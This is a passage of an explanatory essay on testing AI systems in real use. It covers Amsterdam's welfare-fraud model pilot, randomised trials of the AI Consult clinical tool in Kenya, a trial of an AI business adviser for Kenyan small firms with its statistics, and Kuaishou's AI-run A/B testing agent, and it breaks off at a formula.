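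The pilot shows that live testing can reveal faults in a model that passed earlier checks, but it doesn't show that applicants had to bear the risk. The city had already run a silent trial of the first version, and in 2023 it could have run the corrected model silently on new applications while caseworkers still made the selection. That would probably have revealed the excess flags and the reversed bias before anyone was referred to an investigator because of the model, but neither investigation describes such a trial. De Zwart's objection to judging people by past data would still stand, because it does not depend on how well the model performs.

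### What a pilot owes the people in it

People who need welfare cannot realistically refuse to take part in a pilot. Before a city pilots a model on them, it should therefore meet any legal conditions and run every test that does not affect them.

A city piloting such a model should decide in advance which groups to compare, which errors to count and how large a gap would end the pilot. Amsterdam said it would judge Smart Check on bias and on whether it outperformed caseworkers, but the published accounts mention no numerical limits. In October 2023, the city's audit office recommended that the executive discuss with the elected city council how much certainty to require that an algorithm is unbiased. The executive agreed in Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), and promised that high-risk algorithms would need its own approval. The council had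 learned of the Smart Check pilot only in March 2023, the month the city had planned to launch it.

Applicants should know that a model is screening them and how to challenge a mistake. The audit office recommended telling people personally how the city uses their data. The city should also handle flagged applications quickly and provide an advance payment if an investigation delays benefits, so that its experiment doesn't leave applicants without money.

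To find errors the model misses, someone also has to check applications it did not flag. A random sample would be enough, and it would also keep later versions from being trained only on the kinds of people the model already targets. Random checks still burden people nobody suspects, so they should begin with the documents rather than a home visit.

Representatives of the people affected by a pilot should have a say in whether it happens, as well as in its design. Amsterdam's Participation Council could change the list of variables but could not stop the project. A veto might block some useful systems, but the city should at least have been required to answer the council's objection publicly and put the decision to a vote of elected members before launch.

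The people who bear the risk should also stand to benefit. De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. Since July 2025, Amsterdam has used a model for a more helpful purpose, identifying requests that qualify for tax relief, according to the Algorithm Register's *Discharge advice tool*. Staff still make the final decision.

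Finally, the city should give participants the results. Its register entry for Smart Check, last changed in September 2025, marks the model as out of use but gives no results. The entry still lists the advantages the city claimed before the pilot, including fairer treatment of almost all groups and better selection than staff achieve.

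## AI advice to clinicians in Kenya: from quality study to randomised trial

Amsterdam's pilot had no randomised comparison group, so the city was unsure whether its model did better than caseworkers. In 2025, Penda Health, which runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, took part in two tests that each gave an AI tool to randomly chosen clinicians. In the first test, doctors graded the clinicians' notes. In the second, researchers phoned the patients to find out whether their treatment had failed.

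Most Penda patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of medical training and a supervised internship, instead of a doctor. Each time the officer finishes a field in the visit record, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, a tool called AI Consult sends the notes, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's GPT-4o language model. She sees a green tick if the model flags no problems, or a yellow bell if there is advice, which she can open or ignore. A red alert interrupts her until she acknowledges it, but she can then continue without changing anything. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes how a yellow alert prompted Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, to listen to the heart of a baby who seemed to have a cold. She heard an odd sound, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect.

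### The quality study

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared nearly 40,000 visits between 30 January and 18 April 2025. Penda had randomly assigned half the clinicians in each of 15 clinics to use AI Consult. After some clinicians left, 57 had the tool and 49 did not. For the clinicians without it, the tool ran silently and logged the alerts it would have shown.

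A panel of 108 doctors, 29 of them from Kenya, graded the notes of 5,666 randomly chosen visits from 1 to 5, without knowing that the study concerned an AI tool. A score of 1 or 2 meant a clinically meaningful error. From March, after a month in which the clinicians got used to the tool, the reviewers found fewer errors of every type in the visits with AI Consult:

| Type of error | Reduction with AI Consult | 95% interval |
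|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 32% | 22% to 41% |
| Ordering tests | 10% | 1% to 19% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 7% to 24% |
| Treatment | 13% | 7% to 18% |

These are relative reductions. The published figures imply that treatment errors fell from about 57% of visits to 49%, and diagnostic errors from about 35% to 29%. Adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians hardly changed the results for diagnosis and treatment.

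The reviewers often disagreed about whether a visit contained a treatment error. When two of them graded the same visit, their kappa was only 0.22, much closer to chance than to perfect agreement. Random disagreement makes a real difference between groups harder to detect but does not create a false one. A preference shared by all the reviewers could create one, however, and doctors who judge care from notes may well prefer detailed notes. By the end of the study, the typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. When Korom and colleagues had the language model GPT-4.1 grade the notes instead, it found 22% fewer treatment errors with the tool than without it, a larger effect than the doctors found. They suggest the effect may have been larger because a language model had also checked the notes as the clinicians wrote them.

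Penda also phoned patients eight days after their visit, but only 39% answered. Of those, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group did not feel better, a difference that chance could easily explain. OpenAI funded the study, selected the reviewers and employed several authors, which is another reason to want an independent trial.

### Getting clinicians to act on alerts

An earlier version of AI Consult gave advice only when a clinician clicked a button, and clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. The new version ran on every visit, but at first it made little difference to what clinicians did. Penda found that in the first weeks, 35% to 40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, both in the group whose clinicians could see the alerts and in the group whose clinicians could not.

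Staff who watched clinicians at work found that advice arrived too late to be useful when many people used the system at once, a problem that testing had missed. Engineers then cut the average response time to under three seconds. Some clinicians also wrote their notes after the patient had left for the pharmacy, so Penda coached them to write during the visit. From March, respected colleagues at each clinic promoted the tool, and Penda told clinicians how they ranked against their peers in resolving red alerts. The share of visits with unresolved alerts fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at 40% in the other group.

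Korom and colleagues credit this effort with much of the tool's effect. The reduction in treatment errors was 4% in the first month (95% interval from a 3% increase to an 11% reduction) and 13% afterwards. Their explanation is plausible, but the difference between the two periods falls just short of statistical significance, and by the second period the clinicians had also gained practice and the tool had become faster. Visits took longer with AI Consult, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it.

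### Why the trial randomised clinicians

Preparations for the trial began before the quality study had ended. PATH, a global health non-profit, sponsored it with money from the Gates Foundation. PATH's *Large Language Model-Assisted Clinicians versus Unassisted Clinicians in Clinical Decision Making* (2025) states the aim of reducing the number of patients who have to return with unresolved problems or need emergency care. It was published before enrolment began, so this outcome was chosen before there were any results. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues reported the findings in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, published in Nature Medicine in 2026.

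The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, 52 to work with AI Consult and 51 without it. Assigning individual patients would have given more precision for the same number of people, but each officer would then have switched between having the tool and not having it. An officer who learns from an alert will probably use that knowledge on later patients, whichever group they are in. The quality study had already found signs of such learning. In the AI group, the share of visits whose first check came back red fell from 45% to 35%, while it hardly changed in the other group.

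Contamination, in which control patients also benefit from the tool, shrinks the measured difference between the groups. Randomising officers reduces it but does not remove it, since officers at the same clinic talk to each other. The trial also began at Penda four days after the quality study ended. With a fresh random assignment, some control officers had probably just used AI Consult for 11 weeks and may have kept some of what they learned. Assigning whole clinics would have prevented some of this mixing, but 16 clinics are very few units for a trial.

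### The crude result and the adjusted one

Between 22 April and 16 July 2025, 9,691 patients took part. Research assistants who did not know which officers had the tool phoned the patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. Treatment failure meant coming back with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned hospital or emergency care, or suffering a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. Two Kenyan family doctors, who also did not know the patient's group, judged each reported event.

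The main analysis covers 9,347 patients. Treatment failed for 102 of the 4,693 whose officers had AI Consult (2.2%) and for 94 of the 4,654 whose officers did not (2.0%). After adjustment, however, the trial's main estimate shows lower odds of treatment failure with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% interval 0.55 to 1.08).

The odds of an event are the number of people who have it divided by the number who don't. The odds of failure were 102/4,591, or 0.0222, with the tool and 94/4,560, or 0.0206, without it. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 1.08. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and a ratio below 1 means fewer failures with the tool. When an event is rare, the odds are almost the same as the risk, so a ratio of 0.77 means the risk is about 23% lower with the tool.

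The crude ratio of 1.08 became 0.77 after Agweyu and colleagues adjusted for clinic and clinical officer. The adjustment could have this effect because the two groups were very unevenly spread across the clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. The quality study had split the clinicians evenly within each clinic, but the trial report does not describe such a split.

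An invented example with two clinics shows how uneven enrolment can reverse a result:

| | Patients with the tool | Failures | Patients without | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 2,800 | 84 (3%) | 1,200 | 48 (4%) |
| Clinic B | 1,200 | 9 (0.75%) | 2,800 | 28 (1%) |
| Both | 4,000 | 93 (2.3%) | 4,000 | 76 (1.9%) |

The tool prevents a quarter of the failures in each clinic. The overall failure rate is still higher with the tool, because most of the patients who get it attend clinic A, where treatment fails more often anyway. The crude odds ratio is 1.23, but within each clinic it is about 0.75. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

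The trial's model similarly allows each clinic its own underlying failure rate and estimates how much the tool shifts the odds from there. It also allows each officer a separate rate. No officer worked in both groups, so this adjustment cannot compare the same officer's results with and without the tool. It mainly stops one unusual officer with hundreds of patients from dominating the result. The article reports the number of patients by clinic and group but not the number of failures, so readers cannot tell how much of the reversal came from the clinics and how much from a few officers.

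The adjusted figure is still the better estimate, because it accounts for the uneven enrolment and the adjustment was part of the main analysis. Also adjusting for the patient's age, sex and diagnosis, the time of the visit and the officer's experience moves the ratio only slightly, to 0.72 (0.50 to 1.03), and an analysis that pooled the 16 clinics gave 0.76. But the apparent benefit exists only after adjustment. NPR reports a "23% decrease in treatment failures", although the patients in the AI group had slightly more of them.

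### Notes, prescriptions and alerts

A panel of six Kenyan family doctors also graded the notes of 2,000 visits. They rated the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes higher when the officer had AI Consult, with odds ratios of about 1.7 for all three. Because good ratings are common, the share of patients with good ratings rose by much less than the 70% these odds ratios might suggest. If 70% of treatment plans had reached a given rating without the tool, an odds ratio of 1.71 would mean that 80% reached it with the tool.

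The AI tool did not clearly change what the officers prescribed. Among patients with a fever, 76% received antibiotics in the AI group and 79% in the control group. The odds ratio for correct antibiotic use was 0.86, with an interval from 0.48 to 1.55, so a large change in either direction remains possible. Only 59 patients received malaria drugs, so that comparison is even less informative. Officers with the tool did not diagnose or treat high blood pressure more often, and patients in the two groups were equally satisfied.

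Antibiotic spending was $0.15 lower per patient with AI Consult (95% interval $0.04 to $0.25), while running the language model cost $0.04. Agweyu and colleagues decided on the cost analysis after the trial, and they note that the tool's full cost includes more than the model. Coaching like Penda's would add to it, as would longer visits, although the median visit lasted 11 minutes in both groups.

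The doctors also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They considered the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8% of cases, neutral in 4.0%, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4.2%. These figures do not cover the milder yellow advice. The officers followed the red advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The doctors thought the officer's choice was justified in 28.4% of cases. Since nearly all the advice was acceptable, most of the unjustified choices were probably failures to act on good advice.

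A separate safety study by Agweyu and others, covering nearly 1,500 patient visits in African primary care, suggests that clinicians may also be poor at filtering out bad advice. The language model gave 115 actively harmful recommendations, in 7.8% of the visits, and 67 of them ended up in the final notes. Clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62% of all visits.

Uptake in the trial may have been low partly because Agweyu and colleagues added no incentives or enforcement. They wanted to measure the tool's effect in routine care. In the quality study, the clearest effects appeared only once Penda was coaching and ranking the clinicians.

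### Whether better notes mean better care

Agweyu and colleagues have strong evidence that AI Consult improved the notes. Their evidence that it improved care, which they also consider strong, is weaker because the doctors who graded diagnoses and treatment plans never met the patients. If an officer fails to notice that a child is breathing fast, her notes will not mention it, and a diagnosis of a cold will look reasonable to anyone who reads them.

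In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) had 21 community health workers examine patients at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. The workers wrote a care plan for each patient, then revised it after reading advice from a language model. A doctor at the clinic examined and treated the same patient, and later compared the two plans without knowing which was which. University doctors compared a sample of the plans using only the written notes.

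The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients after reading the advice, and most found it helpful. The university doctors preferred the revised plans. But the doctors who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement in the plans, which were no closer to the treatment they had chosen themselves. Laboratory tests did not show a clear gain either. The advice led health workers to drop some malaria tests that would have come back negative, but also to order more unnecessary tests for anaemia and urinary infections. They followed about a third of the recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at picking the ones that brought their plans closer to the examining doctor's.

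The Kano tool gave its advice once, at the end of a consultation. AI Consult can prompt an officer while the patient is still in the room, as it did with Njeri, so it may improve care in ways the Kano tool could not. But the Kano study shows that reviewers who see only the notes can find an improvement that doctors who examined the patients do not, and both Penda studies relied on such reviewers for their clearest results.

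### What clustering costs

Patients of the same officer tend to have similar results, because a careful officer is careful with all of them. Ninety patients who saw the same officer therefore provide less information about the tool than ninety patients who saw ninety different officers. The loss depends on the number of patients per officer, m, and on the intra-cluster correlation, ρ, which is the share of the variation in results that lies between officers. The design effect is the factor by which the sample has to grow to make up for it:

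design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The trial analysed about 91 patients per officer. If the correlation ρ is 0.01, the design effect is 1 + 90 × 0.01 = 1.9, and the 9,347 patients provide about as much information as 4,900 patients who each saw a different officer. The formula assumes that every officer sees the same number of patients, and uneven numbers make the design effect larger.

Before the trial, Agweyu and colleagues assumed a design effect of 1.5, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.006. That assumption seems to have been roughly right. The published interval is about 1.2 times as wide as one that ignores clustering by clinic and officer, which implies a design effect of about 1.4.

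### How many patients a modest benefit needs

The best estimate of the tool's effect is about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, for example a fall from 2.0% to 1.5%. By the rule of 16, detecting this takes:

16 × 0.0175 × 0.9825 / 0.005² ≈ 11,000 patients per group

That is before allowing for clustering. The trial had fewer than 4,700 per group, so its power to detect such a fall was only about 30%.

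The trial was designed to detect a much larger effect, a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1%. The target of 9,000 patients in total, which allowed for the assumed design effect and the loss of 10% of patients, was adequate for an effect of that size. The assumption that the tool might halve failures was a bigger problem than the event rate. Agweyu and colleagues attribute the trial's limited precision to a lower event rate than expected, but the failure rate in the control group was 2.0%, almost exactly what they had assumed.

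The quality study gave little reason to expect so much. Its reviewers found treatment errors in about half of all visits, whereas about 2% of the trial's patients had a treatment failure. Even if every failure resulted from an error, at least 95% of errors led to no failure within two weeks. If the tool prevents 13% of errors regardless of severity, it can be expected to prevent at most 13% of failures, which would lower the failure rate from 2.0% to about 1.74%.

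| Failure rate falls from 2.0% to | Patients per group, no clustering | With a design effect of 1.5 | With a design effect of 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | 2,400 | 3,500 | 4,500 |
| 1.5% | 11,000 | 16,500 | 21,000 |
| 1.74% | 43,000 | 65,000 | 83,000 |

The last row is too pessimistic if AI Consult mainly prevents the dangerous errors, which is the purpose of the red alerts. In the quality study, the reduction in diagnostic errors was about twice as large in visits with a red alert on the diagnosis.

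Penda could not have solved the problem by running the trial for longer. As each officer sees more patients, the design effect grows, and the effective number of patients never exceeds the number of officers divided by ρ. For 103 officers and a ρ of 0.01, that limit is 10,300, less than half of the 22,000 needed to detect a fall to 1.5%. With the trial's own assumption about ρ, the limit is about 18,000, which is still too low. At 91 patients each and a ρ of 0.01, the trial would have needed about 460 officers, more than four times as many as took part.

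Hospital stays and deaths are more serious than return visits but much rarer, affecting 14 patients in the AI group and 17 in the control group. Detecting a fall of a quarter from the control group's rate would take about 120,000 patients in total, again before accounting for clustering. The sponsor asked two outside academics how many patients the trial would need if serious events were added as a main outcome, and they also calculated more than 100,000. The trial's leaders decided not to extend it. Bilal Mateen, PATH's chief AI officer and the trial's senior author, told NPR that an adequate trial would need about 139,000 people.

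### No benefit, or a benefit the trial missed

*Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* summarises the trial as showing an improvement in process but not in outcome. This may be true, since the crude failure rates were almost equal, prescribing hardly changed, and officers often did not act on the alerts. A tool that mostly improves the notes would produce this pattern.

The trial does not show whether the tool reduced failures. The interval for its effect runs from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more, and most of the reductions in that range would be worth $0.04 a patient. The estimate is favourable, but if the tool did nothing, a trial like this would still produce an estimate at least this far from zero about 13% of the time. The tool is unlikely to have halved failures, the effect the trial was designed to find, because the interval's lower limit, as a ratio, is 0.55. A large increase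 in failures is also unlikely, although the trial was far too small to rule out rare serious harm.

Another possibility is that the tool helped patients in ways that measuring treatment failure within 14 days would not detect. In the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, notes that many common conditions get better without much treatment. A patient with a cold usually recovers whether or not the officer treats it correctly. If Njeri had missed the baby's heart defect, the child might have seemed well enough two weeks later that nobody would have recorded a failure.

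Using return visits as a sign of poor care can make good care look worse. In the quality study, patients who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere than patients who received only appropriate ones (7.9% versus 12.3%). A patient who leaves without the antibiotic she expected may go to another clinic to get it. Proxy outcomes in general can mislead in this way, but the problem probably had little effect on the trial, because officers with the tool prescribed antibiotics about as often as officers without it.

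A longer follow-up would help only if the tool changed something that improves health later. Treating high blood pressure, for example, prevents strokes over many years. But officers with AI Consult newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of the patients assessed for it, compared with 5.5% in the control group, and a smaller share of those patients started treatment. Neither difference is statistically significant, but the trial gives no sign of a delayed benefit from treating high blood pressure. Rare findings like the heart defect could still matter, but measuring their effect would take a very large trial.

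More coaching might help Penda more than a newer model would. A newer model might do better than GPT-4o, but the reviewers already considered most of the red advice sound, and better advice would not be enough if officers kept ignoring much of it.

Mateen told NPR that he is working to introduce the tool in other countries. A clinic network could reasonably adopt it because it is cheap and improves the notes, provided the network keeps checking for harmful advice. The network could not honestly tell patients that they will recover better. Before anyone pays for a trial with hundreds of officers, a doctor could re-examine a random sample of patients from both groups on the same day, as the doctors in Kano did. This would take far fewer patients and would show whether officers with AI Consult make better decisions or only write better notes.

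## AI advice to small businesses in Kenya: who gains and who loses

Agweyu and colleagues estimated one average effect of AI Consult for all of Penda's patients. An average near zero can mean that a tool changes nothing, or that it helps some people and harms others. A trial of AI business advice, also in Kenya, found evidence of the second pattern. If a tool's effects vary this way, an organisation elsewhere could get a different average from the same tool because it serves a different mix of people.

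### The WhatsApp adviser

For *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues recruited 640 small business owners in 2023 and gave 322 of them, chosen at random, an adviser built on OpenAI's GPT-4. Owners sent it questions on WhatsApp, and it replied with three to five suggestions. They could type a number to learn more about one. It was instructed to avoid expensive or high-tech ideas. The researchers warned owners that some advice might be wrong and encouraged them to think carefully about what to act on.

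The other 318 owners got links to free training guides from the International Labour Organization. These served as a placebo, because earlier research suggested that such guides have no effect on profits, and there was no sign in the owners' later descriptions of their businesses that they had used them. A placebo was useful because owners reported their own revenue and profits, and people may give more positive answers after being offered help.

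The researchers found the owners through a Facebook advertisement that did not mention AI. Their average age was 26, 68% were men and 53% had completed college. Their businesses included food and clothing sales, farms and internet cafés, and made an average monthly profit of 19,550 shillings, roughly $120. The researchers surveyed the owners three times before the adviser became available and four times in the following months, and 97% completed all seven surveys.

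### Opposite effects on weak and strong businesses

After the adviser became available, monthly profits averaged 25,987 shillings in the AI group and 25,699 in the control group. The main outcome, an index of weekly and monthly revenue and profit, showed no statistically significant average effect. This does not rule out a useful effect, because the 95% interval Otis and colleagues gave in a 2024 draft corresponds to anything from a fall of about 7% in monthly profit to a rise of about 17%.

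Otis and colleagues then divided the owners at the median of their performance before the trial. In the published version, the results were:

| Group | Effect of the adviser | p-value | p-value corrected for several tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| All owners | Not significant | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Weaker half | Nearly 10% worse | Below 0.005 | 0.02 |
| Stronger half | Over 15% better | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Difference between halves | Over 0.20 standard deviations | 0.01 | 0.02 |

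A p-value is the chance of getting a result at least this far from zero if there were no real effect. By this measure, the evidence that weaker businesses lost is better than the evidence that stronger ones gained. The published abstract accordingly says that high performers "may have" benefited, but Columbia Business School's summary of the trial omits this caution. Enthusiasm for the tool might have led stronger owners to overstate their results, but it cannot easily explain why weaker owners reported lower profits.

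### Similar advice, different choices

The two halves used the adviser about equally. About 90% of the weaker owners and 86% of the stronger ones sent it at least one question, and the median number of messages was nine for the weaker owners and eight for the stronger ones. Both groups asked about similar topics and received similar suggestions.

The researchers therefore looked at what owners did with the advice, using the later surveys, in which owners described recent changes to their businesses. Among weaker owners, those with the adviser were 12 percentage points more likely to mention discounts or advertising than those without it. Among stronger owners, the adviser did not significantly change how often they mentioned these, but about 10% more of them mentioned the AI. They also used more unusual words, such as "headphones" and "detergent", which suggests more specific changes.

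*How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, the researchers' article in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, describes a car-wash owner who introduced a popular detergent and sold cold drinks to waiting customers, and a café owner who began renting out gaming accessories. The researchers say every owner received a mix of good and bad suggestions, and the stronger owners were better at choosing between them. Discounts and advertising reduce profits if they don't bring in enough new business.

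Two conversations that Otis and colleagues published in full fit this account, though they involve only two of several hundred owners. A milk seller from the weaker half asked what else to stock, chose dairy products from the adviser's list, and then struggled to find a supplier and to interest customers in yoghurt. A fast-food owner from the stronger half objected that local customers could not afford unusual dishes, and asked how to limit the risk of new ideas.

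The evidence for this explanation is much weaker than the evidence for the split itself. The search for discounts and advertising counted any text containing "free", "offer" or "reduc", so it would include an owner who wrote that she now offers haircuts. These words appeared in 55% of descriptions from stronger owners without the adviser and 53% of those from weaker owners with it, so discounts and advertising can't be bad for businesses in general. They may still hurt a shop with thin margins, but comparing texts doesn't show that the owners who cut prices were the ones who lost money.

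The researchers also developed this explanation after seeing the results. They had planned to test seven other explanations, using survey questions on subjects such as management practices and innovation, but found no consistent pattern. In a February 2024 draft, Otis and colleagues had instead suggested that the split arose because weaker owners sought help with harder tasks.

### Could the split be chance?

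Anyone who divides a trial into enough subgroups will find one that seems to respond differently. The 1988 report of ISIS-2, a large trial of aspirin after suspected heart attacks, showed this by dividing patients by star sign. Aspirin clearly saved lives overall but appeared slightly harmful to people born under Gemini or Libra. With 20 independent comparisons and no real differences, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

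Otis and colleagues took several precautions. They registered their analysis plan on 21 August 2023, before the follow-up surveys, and it named only three splits: earlier performance, gender and previous use of ChatGPT. They then corrected for having made three comparisons with the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false findings among the results that researchers call significant. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, multiplies each by the number of tests and divides it by its rank:

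- Earlier performance: 0.01 × 3 / 1 = 0.03
- Gender: 0.24 × 3 / 2 = 0.36
- ChatGPT use: 0.52 × 3 / 3 = 0.52

Only the split by earlier performance remains significant. The researchers also tested the difference between the two halves directly. Many subgroup claims rest instead on a significant result in one group and a non-significant result in the other, which can easily happen when the true effects are the same.

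Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the gap, but its size is uncertain. An estimate of 0.20 standard deviations with a p-value of 0.01 implies a 95% interval of roughly 0.05 to 0.35. The estimate also changed as the researchers revised their analysis of the same 640 owners. It was 0.27 in one 2024 draft, nearly 0.25 in another version (*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*), and just over 0.20 in the published version.

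The registered plan listed four versions of the main index, and the paper concentrates on two. The other two used a logarithm-like transformation. There is good reason to set them aside, because such transformations exaggerate the importance of businesses that report zero and can give different answers depending on whether the data are in shillings or thousands of shillings. Still, the split was weakest in those two versions.

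The best safeguard is a second trial designed mainly to test this one split. It would have to be large, because detecting a difference in effects between two equally variable halves of a sample takes about four times as many people as detecting an average effect of the same size.

### Later trials in firms

Nobody appears to have published such a repeat with other small businesses. The most relevant later trial is *Mapping AI into Production*, which covered 515 high-growth startups. Startups that received information about how other firms had reorganised their work around AI found 44% more uses for it than the control group. According to the news site gentic.news, they also earned 1.9 times as much revenue and needed 39% less capital.

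If these figures are right, the effect on revenue is far larger than any in the Kenyan trial. But a few very successful startups can double a group's average, so the 1.9 figure may not reflect the effect on a typical firm. The startup trial is also a poor test of whether the Kenyan split recurs, because high-growth startups include few businesses like the struggling shops in Kenya, and participants received examples from other firms instead of advice from a chatbot.

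In *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) ran randomised experiments on millions of users and products at an online retailer. The effect on sales varied between uses of AI, from nothing detectable to a gain of 16.3%, depending on how much the AI improved on what the company already did in each case. Product returns and customer ratings did not get worse. Because the experiments covered only one company, they can't show whether weaker companies lose.

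Two trials may provide better evidence. One in the UK, which Aristidou (2025) registered as *AI Adoption*, runs until the end of 2026. It will measure the performance of small and medium-sized firms partly from official company records, so it will not rely only on owners' reports. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab is running the other to find out which types of firm benefit most.

### From "it worked there" to "it will work here"

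Suppose a bank in another country wants to offer the adviser to its small business customers. In *Evidence-Based Policy* (2012), the philosopher Nancy Cartwright and the policy expert Jeremy Hardie argue that a good trial establishes only that something worked where it was tested. To conclude that the adviser will work in its own country, the bank also needs reasons to think that the adviser can affect profits in the same way there, and that the other conditions it depends on are present.

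One of their examples is class size. In a randomised trial in Tennessee, pupils learned more in smaller classes. California then cut class sizes across the state, with disappointing results. The Tennessee trial was sound, but its success depended on having enough qualified teachers and classrooms for the extra classes, which California lacked. The business adviser's success might similarly depend on conditions such as reliable suppliers, spare cash to try an idea, and an owner who can recognise a bad one.

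### Reweighting the Kenyan result

If the only important difference between two places is their mix of businesses, the bank can adjust for it by reweighting:

local effect = sum over groups of (effect in the group × local share of the group)

With a gain of 15% for strong businesses and a loss of 10% for weak ones, the adviser's average effect where 30% of businesses are strong is 0.3 × 15% − 0.7 × 10% = −2.5%. An earlier draft of the paper put the loss at 8%, which gives somewhat different results:

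| Share of strong businesses | Average effect with a 10% loss | Average effect with an 8% loss |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | −2.5% | −1.1% |
| 50% | +2.5% | +3.5% |
| 70% | +7.5% | +8.1% |

With the published figures, the adviser breaks even where 40% of businesses are strong.

These averages are too uncertain for the bank to be confident whether the effect is positive or negative in either place. The p-values imply a standard error of about 8 percentage points for the strong businesses and at most 3.5 for the weak ones. The 95% interval for the average therefore runs from about −9% to +4% where 30% of businesses are strong, and from about −4% to +19% where 70% are.

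The formula also counts every business equally. If strong businesses earn four times as much as weak ones, total profits at the first location rise by about 6%, even though 70% of owners are worse off. A bank interested in total lending might call this a success, but a charity that works with poor shopkeepers would not.

The bank then has to decide which of its customers are strong. If it used the local median as the threshold, half of them would always count as strong. It could instead use the Kenyan median, converted into local prices. But if high profits in the trial were a sign of good judgement, a fixed threshold might misclassify many businesses in a richer country, where an owner with poor judgement can still earn more than a capable one in Kenya.

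### What reweighting assumes

Reweighting assumes that strong and weak businesses in the new place would each respond as their counterparts in the Kenyan trial did. This assumption fails if the two places also differ in something else that changes the effect, such as the owners' education. Reweighting also cannot fill gaps in the original sample. The Kenyan trial provides little evidence about 60-year-old shopkeepers who have never used Facebook.

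The bank's AI adviser, and what its customers would use without it, must also be similar to those in the trial. The bank would probably use a newer model than GPT-4, which might make fewer bad suggestions. Its customers might also have other AI tools already. In the trial's baseline data, 36% of owners used ChatGPT at least weekly, although according to the researchers' article for managers, 80% had never used generative AI.

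Finally, the effect must stay the same when many more businesses use the adviser. The trial's participants came from all over Kenya and rarely competed with each other. If every food stall on a street received the same advice to cut prices, they could all earn lower profits without gaining customers. Otis and colleagues raise this possibility, but their trial could not test it.

### Early sites can be unusually favourable

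Even reweighting with detailed data can give the wrong answer. In *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (2015), the economist Hunt Allcott studied 111 randomised trials of letters that compared American households' energy use with that of their neighbours. He used detailed household data from the first 10 trials to predict the savings in the next 101, and his predictions were substantially too high.

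Part of the reason was that the first power companies to adopt the letters tended to serve areas where people cared more about the environment. They also started with heavy users, who had more energy to save. Allcott calls this site selection bias. Even perfectly randomised early trials could mislead later adopters, because nobody had chosen the sites at random.

AI pilots are open to the same bias, since the organisations that volunteer first often have keen staff and good data. The direction of any bias in the Kenyan trial is unclear. Young, mostly college-educated owners who completed three surveys may be better than most owners at using a chatbot, but they may also have less business experience. Trials at several sites would let the bank estimate how much the effect varies between them, but this trial covers only one programme.

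### Testing the adviser locally

The bank could instead use the Kenyan result to design its own trial. If its customers' profits vary as much as those in the Kenyan study and it surveys them as often, it would need about 300 weak businesses to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% loss. To have the same chance of detecting a 15% gain among strong businesses, it would need about 760, because their profits vary more.

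A follow-up trial should register the split between stronger and weaker businesses in advance and set a rule for withdrawing the adviser from weaker businesses if they lose money. It could also randomly give some of the weaker businesses a version that asks about costs and margins before suggesting a discount. The researchers recommend giving such tools more information about the business and warning users about tactics that destroy margins, but their trial did not test either. They gave every owner who had the adviser a general warning, which was evidently not enough to prevent the losses among weaker businesses, if those losses are real.

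## A/B tests of AI-written recommendation strategies at Kuaishou

A bank would need hundreds of customers and months of surveys to test the business adviser on them. A large online service can test a proposal on far more people within days, because its computers decide what each person sees and record what they buy. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app with its own shop, has used such tests to let an AI system improve the shop's recommendations. The system writes a change, real shoppers use it, and the system uses the result to write its next change. *A/B Agent* (Jiang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that the last of five AI strategies raised sales by 4.829%, compared with 2.679% for a human expert's strategy.

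### From request to live test

Recommendation software scores videos for each user and shows the highest-scoring ones. A strategy changes this process, for example by giving more weight to videos that people tend to replay. Engineers normally tune such changes by hand. They choose settings, run an A/B test, spend several hours studying the results and try again.

A/B Agent, which runs on the GLM-5.1 language model, takes a description of the goal, looks up similar past experiments and drafts recommendation strategies with exact settings. AI judges score the drafts, and the system revises them. The draft with the highest overall score then goes through automatic checks and human review. The reviewers can stop a strategy that might endanger the system, but they don't edit strategies or judge whether a strategy will increase sales.

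Each strategy then runs on 10% of real traffic, and a control group of the same size keeps the existing recommendations. The agent compares the results with those of earlier versions. It adjusts the settings of a promising strategy, or looks for a different one if the gains stall or a guardrail metric gets worse.

### Trading sales against guardrails

The core metric is gross merchandise value, the total value of goods sold, from short videos. The four guardrail metrics are watch time, live-stream sales, total platform sales, and total platform orders. Kuaishou needs the guardrails because shopping videos compete with the platform's other content for the same screen, so a strategy could raise short-video sales just by taking buyers away from live streams.

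The agent combines all these changes into one number, the utility of a strategy:

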